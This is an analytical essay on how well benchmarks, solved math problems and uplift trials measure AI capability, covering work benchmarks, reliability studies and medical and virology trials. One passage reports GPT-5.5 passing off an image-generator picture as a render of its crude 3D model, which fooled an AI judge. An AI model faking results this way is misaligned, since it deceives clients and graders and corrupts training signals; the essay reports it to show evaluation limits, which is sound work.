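The list of solved problems could still exaggerate what AI can do, because people hear mostly about the successes. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 October results. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved only special cases. So the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. A 6% success rate on major open problems would be excellent for a mathematician. But the problems the model solved may have something in common that suits AI, just as the first system to pass a benchmark may have skills that happen to suit the test.

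djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoids part of this problem by starting from a list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them, and counting how many have been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. This is much better evidence than a count of papers. Submissions to the main preprint site have doubled in some areas within a year, but, as *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out, it is difficult to put a value on them.

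Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to djbinder. Leech and colleagues get a similar share, 21%, for the October release, though the two counts probably overlap. These figures are evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The suspicion was plausible because a machine can try a great many numbers and needs only one failure to refute a claim about all of them, while a proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once. Deep Blue searched in roughly this way. Some counterexamples are also very hard to find by search. Nobody could discover an exotic sphere by testing spaces one at a time, because each would need its own proof that no smooth match exists.

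The model's ability is broad at least within mathematics, since the October results cover most of the subject's main areas. Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from a distant field. The model used this trick, and two papers that build on it, in its solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

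### Answers that a computer can check

Many people explain these results by how easy proofs are to check. Proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, are precise enough for a program to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and nobody has read it all. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted every step. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, another mathematician announced a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Readers found problems in it within hours, and Masullo says it is far from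 ready.

Automatic checking makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and it also helps when the model is used. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof at each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

and the checker will pick out the correct one. A company could also ask a model for 300 plans for entering a new market, but someone would have to judge them all, and might not know for years whether they had chosen well. So a model that is right 1% of the time can be superb at mathematics and useless for strategy.

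In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) compares this with training robots in simulation. The company Figure taught a simulated robot to walk with years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot could then walk without any changes. Teaching a robot to hammer a nail this way is much harder. The floor doesn't respond to the robot, but a hammer shifts in the robot's grip, and if the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulation.

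Lee thinks mathematics and programming are like walking, because a training environment can reproduce them almost exactly. Most other office professions involve people, who are far harder to simulate than tools such as hammers, so Lee doubts that AI will massively disrupt those professions by 2028. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), similarly see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

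Mathematics itself provides some evidence for this explanation. Lean will accept a correct proof however badly it is explained, and some of the explanations are terrible. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and no explanation of why the earlier work it mentioned applied. Alpöge released no ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. These proofs are like the code that passed its tests but that maintainers would not merge. However, when Moshkovitz asked Astra for clear statements of what one part of the proof established, it pieced them together from all over the paper. So models may be able to explain proofs better than these papers suggest, and OpenAI may have cared more about publishing hundreds of results than about making them readable.

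The explanation also doesn't fit the 2025 Olympiad well, because the models wrote proofs in ordinary language that no simple program could mark. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, said at the time that this had required going beyond training on clear-cut, checkable rewards. In a later test of research problems, 30 mathematicians marked the answers by hand. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems got a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems. So models can do well without a formal checker. But Olympiad proofs are still easier to judge than business plans, because mathematicians nearly always agree in the end about whether a written proof is correct.

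### Whether the ability carries over

If the models succeed at mathematics by reasoning well in general, they should also be good at many other things. Finding a hard proof involves remembering work from distant fields, noticing that two situations are alike, trying a simpler case first and giving up on approaches that fail. An engineer working out why a bridge failed needs the same habits. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. It is hard to imagine a system doing that with methods that work on only one kind of problem.

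A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has advantages that an engineer lacks. The problem can be stated in a few lines and never changes, and everything needed to solve it can be found in the published literature or worked out by thinking. An engineer may need to visit the site, or to notice that a contractor is lying. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding is intellectually much easier, but the planner may have to deal with a caterer who doesn't reply or a couple who don't know what they want until they see it.

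A model's success doesn't by itself show whether it is generally capable. GPT-5.6 Sol was strong at mathematics and weak at the ARC-AGI-3 games, but its harness explains part of that weakness. Astra is excellent at both, but its skill at one may not have transferred to the other. Developers train a single model on mathematics, code and many other tasks, so Astra's training could have covered both.

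A better test is to train a model only on mathematics and see what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate written solutions often became worse at other tasks, while those trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, improved at other tasks as well. The training method therefore seems to matter as much as the subject, and the leading companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

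The benefit may not reach every field. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on six kinds of problem and tested how practice in one affected the others. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after practice on other kinds of problem, but needed direct practice to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers suggest that practice elsewhere helps with the first three because models have already read so much about them.

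These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, so transfer could be stronger in the systems that solved the famous problems. They also measured transfer mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They support the idea that mathematical training improves reasoning beyond mathematics, but they are weak evidence that it helps with tasks where success is hard to define, such as planning a wedding or devising a market strategy.

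Yudkowsky is worried about a different kind of transfer, in which developers apply the same training methods to new fields. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. This means nobody can say it was picked afterwards because it suited machines. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI.

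This is compatible with much of what Lee says. A model that proves the Riemann hypothesis might be useless for planning a wedding, but its developers could still make it superhuman in any field where they can build a reliable test. They would have to do this one field at a time, and their progress would depend on how much important work they can find a way to grade.

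## Tests made from paid work

Developers can train a model on any work they can grade, but grading ordinary professional work is difficult. Several groups have tried to do it by building tests from tasks that people do for pay, such as preparing a price quote, animating an advertisement or programming a machine tool. These tests are all meant to measure economically useful work, yet a model can match experts on one and fail almost every task on another.

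### Who writes the tasks and who marks them

OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), covers 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's answer with an expert's, without being told which is which.

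The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report buying most of its projects from freelancers on Upwork, for an average of $41 each. Clients had originally paid for most of the projects, so that work had already satisfied a customer.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test from a team led by the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 professionals supplied projects they had already finished. The model works on a virtual computer with professional software installed, and scripts mark most of the results.

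| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 1,490 |
| Authors | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Freelancers, from past projects | Professionals, from past projects |
| Time for a person | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | Hours to weeks |
| What the model receives | A request and any reference files | A client's brief and input files | A description, input files and software |
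| Grader | Experts in the occupation | Three trained evaluators | Mostly scripts |
| Success | At least as good as the expert's work | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a reasonable client | Full marks |

### The gap in scores

In autumn 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and a success rate of 1.7% on the index.

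| Test | Best score, autumn 2025 | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | – | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) |

The GDPval figure for February comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison written for Epoch AI. It also gives a score of 71% for the standard GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a score of 2.5% for GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting. More reasoning might have helped, but no model had scored above 4.2% at that point. So one of the first models to clearly overtake experts on GDPval could do almost none of the freelance projects in the index.

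Scores on the index then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the last figure as 16.1%. Part of the rise comes from a better harness. In 2025 the in-house harness normally stopped after an hour. The new models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

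Even so, the gap between the best scores has not closed. It was 45 percentage points in autumn 2025 and is 58 points for the later scores in the table, although those scores come from different models and were recorded five months apart. Fable 5 still failed about five out of six projects.

The same three models also took Agents' Last Exam, using much the same software. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks, Fable 5 22.0% and Opus 4.8 15.8%. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were about level on this test, but Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5 on the freelance projects, so either result alone would have predicted the other poorly.

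### A quote, a set of earbuds and a machine tool

In one GDPval task, which Brand and Burnham summarise, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces another spreadsheet.

One project in the Remote Labor Index is to advertise new earbuds. The model gets five pictures and has to deliver 3D models of the earbuds and their case, and five short animations that show features such as the replaceable battery. The freelancer who did the project reported spending 60 hours on it.

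Agents' Last Exam includes tasks in which the model writes instructions for a computer-controlled cutting machine. To score this kind of work, a script usually starts by checking basic conditions, such as whether the tool would crash into anything, and any failure makes the whole score zero. If the work passes, the script measures how closely the finished surface and dimensions match the expert's.

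Length is the most obvious difference between the quote and the earbuds. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Brand and Burnham also cover APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law. Its tasks take people only two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. Its designers adjusted the tasks to make them harder for models, but length alone clearly doesn't determine the score.

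Vague instructions don't explain the difference between the two tests well either. The index's creators checked that every brief and its files contained everything needed to finish the project. The earbuds brief does let the animator choose the camera angles, lighting and movement, and a GDPval experiment suggests that this kind of freedom is difficult for models. OpenAI cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length by removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the answer. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context, but the drop was much smaller than the difference between GDPval and the index.

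On GDPval, satisfying a client was probably easier for GPT-5 than matching an expert. Its answers lost at most 61% of the comparisons, and when OpenAI had further experts rate the losing answers, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the others were "acceptable but subpar". If all the winning answers were usable, about 0.61 × 0.29 = 18% of GPT-5's work was unfit for use. It would have scored about 82% on a test that required only acceptable work.

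The most likely remaining explanation is the type of work. GDPval is mostly research and writing, usually delivered as a single document. The index is mostly design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Its makers excluded several kinds of writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so the scores are lower by design. Even within the index, the early successes included written reports, simple images, sound editing and code for interactive charts.

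A project with several parts can also fail because the parts don't match. Evaluators found inconsistencies in 14.8% of the early AI work, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. They judged 45.6% of the work to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Fable 5's mistakes are subtler. Its redesign of an engagement ring looked good at first glance, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and a jeweller would not have accepted the design.

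### Checking the work automatically

The freelance projects are also hard to grade automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall score for four earlier models agreed with the human evaluators' score. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%.

One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs shows what such a judge can miss. The client had asked for realistic pictures of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom. Anyone who opened the model could see the picture was fake, but the judge couldn't use the software well enough to check reliably. A developer who used this judge to train an AI model would partly reward it for convincing fakes.

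Sun and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing tasks with checkable results. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", for example, but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the copy with the original. The low scores on their test are therefore evidence that a task can be easy to check and still hard for AI. About three quarters of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures they examined came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Lacking specialist knowledge, the model often improvised a script instead of using the software a professional would use.

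The pass rate also makes the models look further from success than they are, because a result that meets nine of ten requirements counts as a failure. On the easiest group of tasks, GPT-5.5 earned 64.7% of the available marks but passed 38.1% of the tasks. On the hardest group, no system passed more than one task in 38, but the designers had put tasks in that group because most agents failed them. Developers can now train on similar tasks that are marked automatically, so these scores may well rise quickly, as they did on the coding benchmarks.

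### Succeeding every time

All of these scores are averages, and an employer also needs to know whether a model that did a job correctly today will do it correctly tomorrow. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts. If it always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks, the employer can assign it only those tasks. If every attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that it does the same job correctly five times in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%.

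Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, and ran each one five times. They measured the consistency of the results on a task as

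consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Four successes out of five give only 0.36.

Consistency remained low, and an overall measure of reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate progress in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Models handled tool errors well, but many were still sensitive to rewording that didn't change the meaning, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Newer models were better at estimating how often they were right but, on the general tasks, not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

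Newer models may still fail less often than older ones. The researchers deliberately measured consistency separately from accuracy, so a model that always fails is perfectly consistent and becomes less consistent when it starts to succeed occasionally. A model can therefore become much more useful while its consistency stays the same. Two sets of tasks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about work in general.

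Reliability still has a large effect on how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed 109 minutes to check an answer, and had to do the whole task again if the answer wasn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

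so the expert works only about 1.12 times as fast as before. If GPT-5 could say reliably which of its answers were good, nobody would need to check them, and the expected time would fall to about 251 minutes. The estimate is rough, since an expert can often repair a flawed answer instead of starting again, but most of the 90-fold advantage would still disappear.

### Claude Fable 5.2 in different fields

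Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, some months after the results above. Mollick tried it on several kinds of work, usually with only a short request. These informal trials had no blind marking or human competitor, but they covered more varied work than most benchmarks do.

In one trial, Mollick wanted to play games on a tiny keyboard with a few coloured lights, a knob and a joystick, but knew of no public instructions for programming it. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, then wrote six games that worked the first time.

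Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of Mollick's time. Fable compared 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and estimated a 20–40% chance of success. Mollick, who evaluates business plans professionally, would have been impressed if a team of business students had submitted this one at the end of a semester. But Mollick stopped the trial before the launch, worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return. The trial is good evidence that Fable can plan a business, but it did not test whether Fable could run one.

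In the third trial, Mollick asked Fable for a fun and engaging version of a notoriously hard university literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The original course had 6,000 pages of reading. Fable researched it and built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works. It had other agents review every word and compare the claims with the sources. Mollick found no major errors in his own checks.

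The first version was nevertheless a dull fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a childish game in which the reader had to ring bells. It also confidently explained the poems' rhythm and word choice without taking into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it had not found any of them itself.

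Mollick wonders whether the AI's taste or his instructions were at fault. The first version can't be blamed on the instructions, because he had asked for fun from the start. Fable's reviewing agents could check facts against sources, but they had no source to check for whether the site was boring. A good human editor would probably have noticed that it was.

The value of such work depends on whether someone comments on it. After a few comments from Mollick, Fable produced a site that he thinks would have taken people months. The site's dull first version would probably have failed on the Remote Labor Index, where no client sees a draft. The index may therefore underestimate what a model can do with a little supervision, while giving a fairer idea of what it can do alone.

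### What a whole job includes

Sun and colleagues say that a model that saturated their test would be ready for real professional use. Brand and Burnham are more cautious about the tests they compare, and expect models with high scores to change people's work rather than replace it, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Programmers' recent experience supports this view, since AI has greatly increased the amount of code they write but has had much less effect on finished software.

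The tests also cover only part of the economy. Sun and colleagues divide digital work into 55 fields and find that GDPval covers 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index 14. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that tests of AI agents in general are not concentrated in the areas that account for most human work and its economic value. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends that test makers state which work a test represents and which part of that work it scores. For the earbuds, the score covers the finished files but not the conversations in which a client decides what to ask for.

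All three tests largely leave out dealing with people. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on communication between people, unwritten knowledge or a company's private software. The index excludes tutoring, project management and any other work that requires teamwork or talking with the client. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Agents' Last Exam grades files and other digital products, so it cannot measure whether a lawyer has kept a client's trust.

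Some researchers have tried to fill this gap with simulations. *DAYJOB* (2026), which presents a newer test of work in healthcare and finance, mentions an earlier test called TheAgentCompany, where the model works in a simulated software firm with simulated colleagues. These colleagues can answer questions, but it is much harder to simulate a colleague's long-standing resentment of a project.

None of the three tests includes physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do physical tasks that take up 34% of American working hours, though mostly in limited settings, and that they can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. Most of this work lies outside general capability as defined here, which concerns cognitive tasks. But a model could also get full marks on all three tests without being able to teach a pupil, negotiate with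 a supplier or calm an angry customer, which are cognitive tasks.

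## Medical and virology tests, and trials with ordinary users

Tests of paid work mostly leave out dealing with people, and so do the medical and virology exams on which AI models reached expert scores early. In these two fields, researchers have also run uplift trials like those with software developers, and their results differed greatly from the models' own scores.

### Ten medical scenarios

By 2025, language models were getting nearly perfect marks on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial that tested whether members of the public could use that knowledge.

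Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of the kind people face at home. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions they had in mind. The three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

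The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, one had Llama 3 and one had Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

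| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, whichever model they had. The control group, who could use a search engine, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did not differ measurably in choosing the level of care.

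### Where the conversations went wrong

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time when a user described it to them, a drop of 26 percentage points. Users named a relevant condition in their final answers even less often, by at least another 34 points.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to explain the first loss. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

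The second loss came from users choosing badly among the model's suggestions. The model suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, it recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

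Patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter, so doctors ask them questions. An exam question already contains the relevant facts, so a model can get full marks without having to find out anything from a patient. Some of what looks like the user's failure therefore reflects the models' lack of skill at questioning patients, which the exam did not test.

Bean and colleagues tested whether a developer could have predicted the problem. They picked 236 licensing-style questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, and compared each model's score with its users' results. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then had another language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real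 people, and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem completely. The paper cites one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both studies the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help.

The Oxford participants were not ill, however. They were paid £2.25 to relay symptoms from a written description, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well. The three models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit.

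### The Virology Capabilities Test

The gap between test scores and practical usefulness has attracted more attention in virology, because the knowledge being tested could also help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies use scores on these tests to help decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and more than half include an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one model's results on part of the test, describes VCT as a measure of practical virology knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

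Each question comes with several statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it selects exactly the true ones. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance with four statements, and each additional statement halves that chance. Experts averaged about 22%, even though they could spend 15 to 30 minutes on a question and consult any source except an AI or a colleague.

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. Scores have kept rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest model about 61%, excluding questions it refused to answer. The model also scored about 61% on a new version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so clever guessing probably explains little of its lead.

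If the test shows how much a model helps in practice, a beginner with o3 should have had help similar to an expert virologist's. Two groups of researchers tested this with models from the first half of 2025, one using problems on a computer and the other in a real laboratory.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT. Ten people without a science background answered the shorter questions over two months, using AI on every other task. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

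The beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests that both groups took.

Even with AI, the beginners got most of the problems wrong, which makes the multiple less impressive. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, puts their accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with them. A beginner who copied a model's answer would have matched the model, so people must sometimes have rejected a correct answer or led the model to change it. With only ten people on the shorter tests, a few unusually good or bad users could have shifted the results.

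### Novices in a laboratory

Until 2025, trials of AI help in a real laboratory had ten participants at most or lasted only a short time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

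The participants came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It was 5.2% in the AI group (four of 77) and 6.6% in the internet group (five of 76).

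Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results beforehand, and hardly any of them expected this (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone asked | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

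The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is to learn alone, which is a reason to be careful with expert opinion about what a test score means for beginners.

The other results were a little better for AI. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial suggests that AI helped somewhat, and it makes a very large effect unlikely.

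### What a trial measures that a test does not

In a test like the VCT, an expert has written the question in technical language and included the details that matter. A beginner in a laboratory may see only that something looks cloudy, without knowing whether that is a problem or what a virologist would call it. The expert who wrote the test question has already worked out what to ask, which is a large part of the work.

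A trial also includes hands-on work. Participants in both the AI group and the internet group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than to learn from a description. The AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

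Experiments also require persistence, which answering test questions doesn't. A participant whose experiment fails in the third week has to work out why and decide whether to try again. Participants could repeat a task as often as they liked, but a sixth of them dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not having finished. AI might help by keeping people going, even when its advice is ordinary. The AI group did start more of the tasks and get further with them.

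All this makes trials slow. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its researchers (METR, 2026). The cost is a smaller obstacle than the time, because benchmarks can be expensive too. The VCT cost an estimated $0.4 million and another biology benchmark $2.9 million. Companies typically have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during the trial. The researcher suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what scores on the quicker benchmarks mean.

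### Why a null result can mislead

A headline such as "AI gave no significant help" may mean only that the trial was too small to show whether AI helped. The AI group had four successes and the other group had five, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, and two more would have put AI ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial's main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

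The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, accordingly describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

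This objection doesn't apply to the Oxford trial, which had 600 answers in each group. Its chatbot users were clearly worse than the control group at naming conditions, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Both trials, though, tested models that companies had replaced by the time the results appeared. In software, METR's early trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down, but about a year later newer models were speeding them up. Even accurate results from a trial may therefore not apply to the models people are using when they read about it.

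Participants may also have been bad at using AI. Those in the laboratory trial had four hours of training and sent an average of 23 messages a day. But 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work, though many VCT questions rely on images. More practice might have helped them, but people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not noticeably more successful at growing cells. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a later study with 527 teams of non-experts, tried to balance AI experience across its groups. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show what people would achieve after a year of regular use.

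The participants were unrepresentative in the other direction too. Most were undergraduates and half were studying biology, so they were probably better prepared than the average member of the public. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials.

### The laboratory trial reconsidered

Many people took the laboratory result as proof that beginners can't do dangerous biology because they lack hands-on skill, and that nobody can learn this skill from text. The original figures for one of the core tasks seemed to support this. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the task, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed it. The models seemed to have given good advice that the beginners couldn't carry out.

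*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many of the 56 people originally counted as having the right materials had requested them along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong materials and another four chose the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 12 of 56 (21%) by the original count.

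The models often gave wrong advice about choosing the materials and the method, even though this requires no manual skill and a model with an expert's score might be expected to get it right. This was also the only one of the five tasks where the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group.

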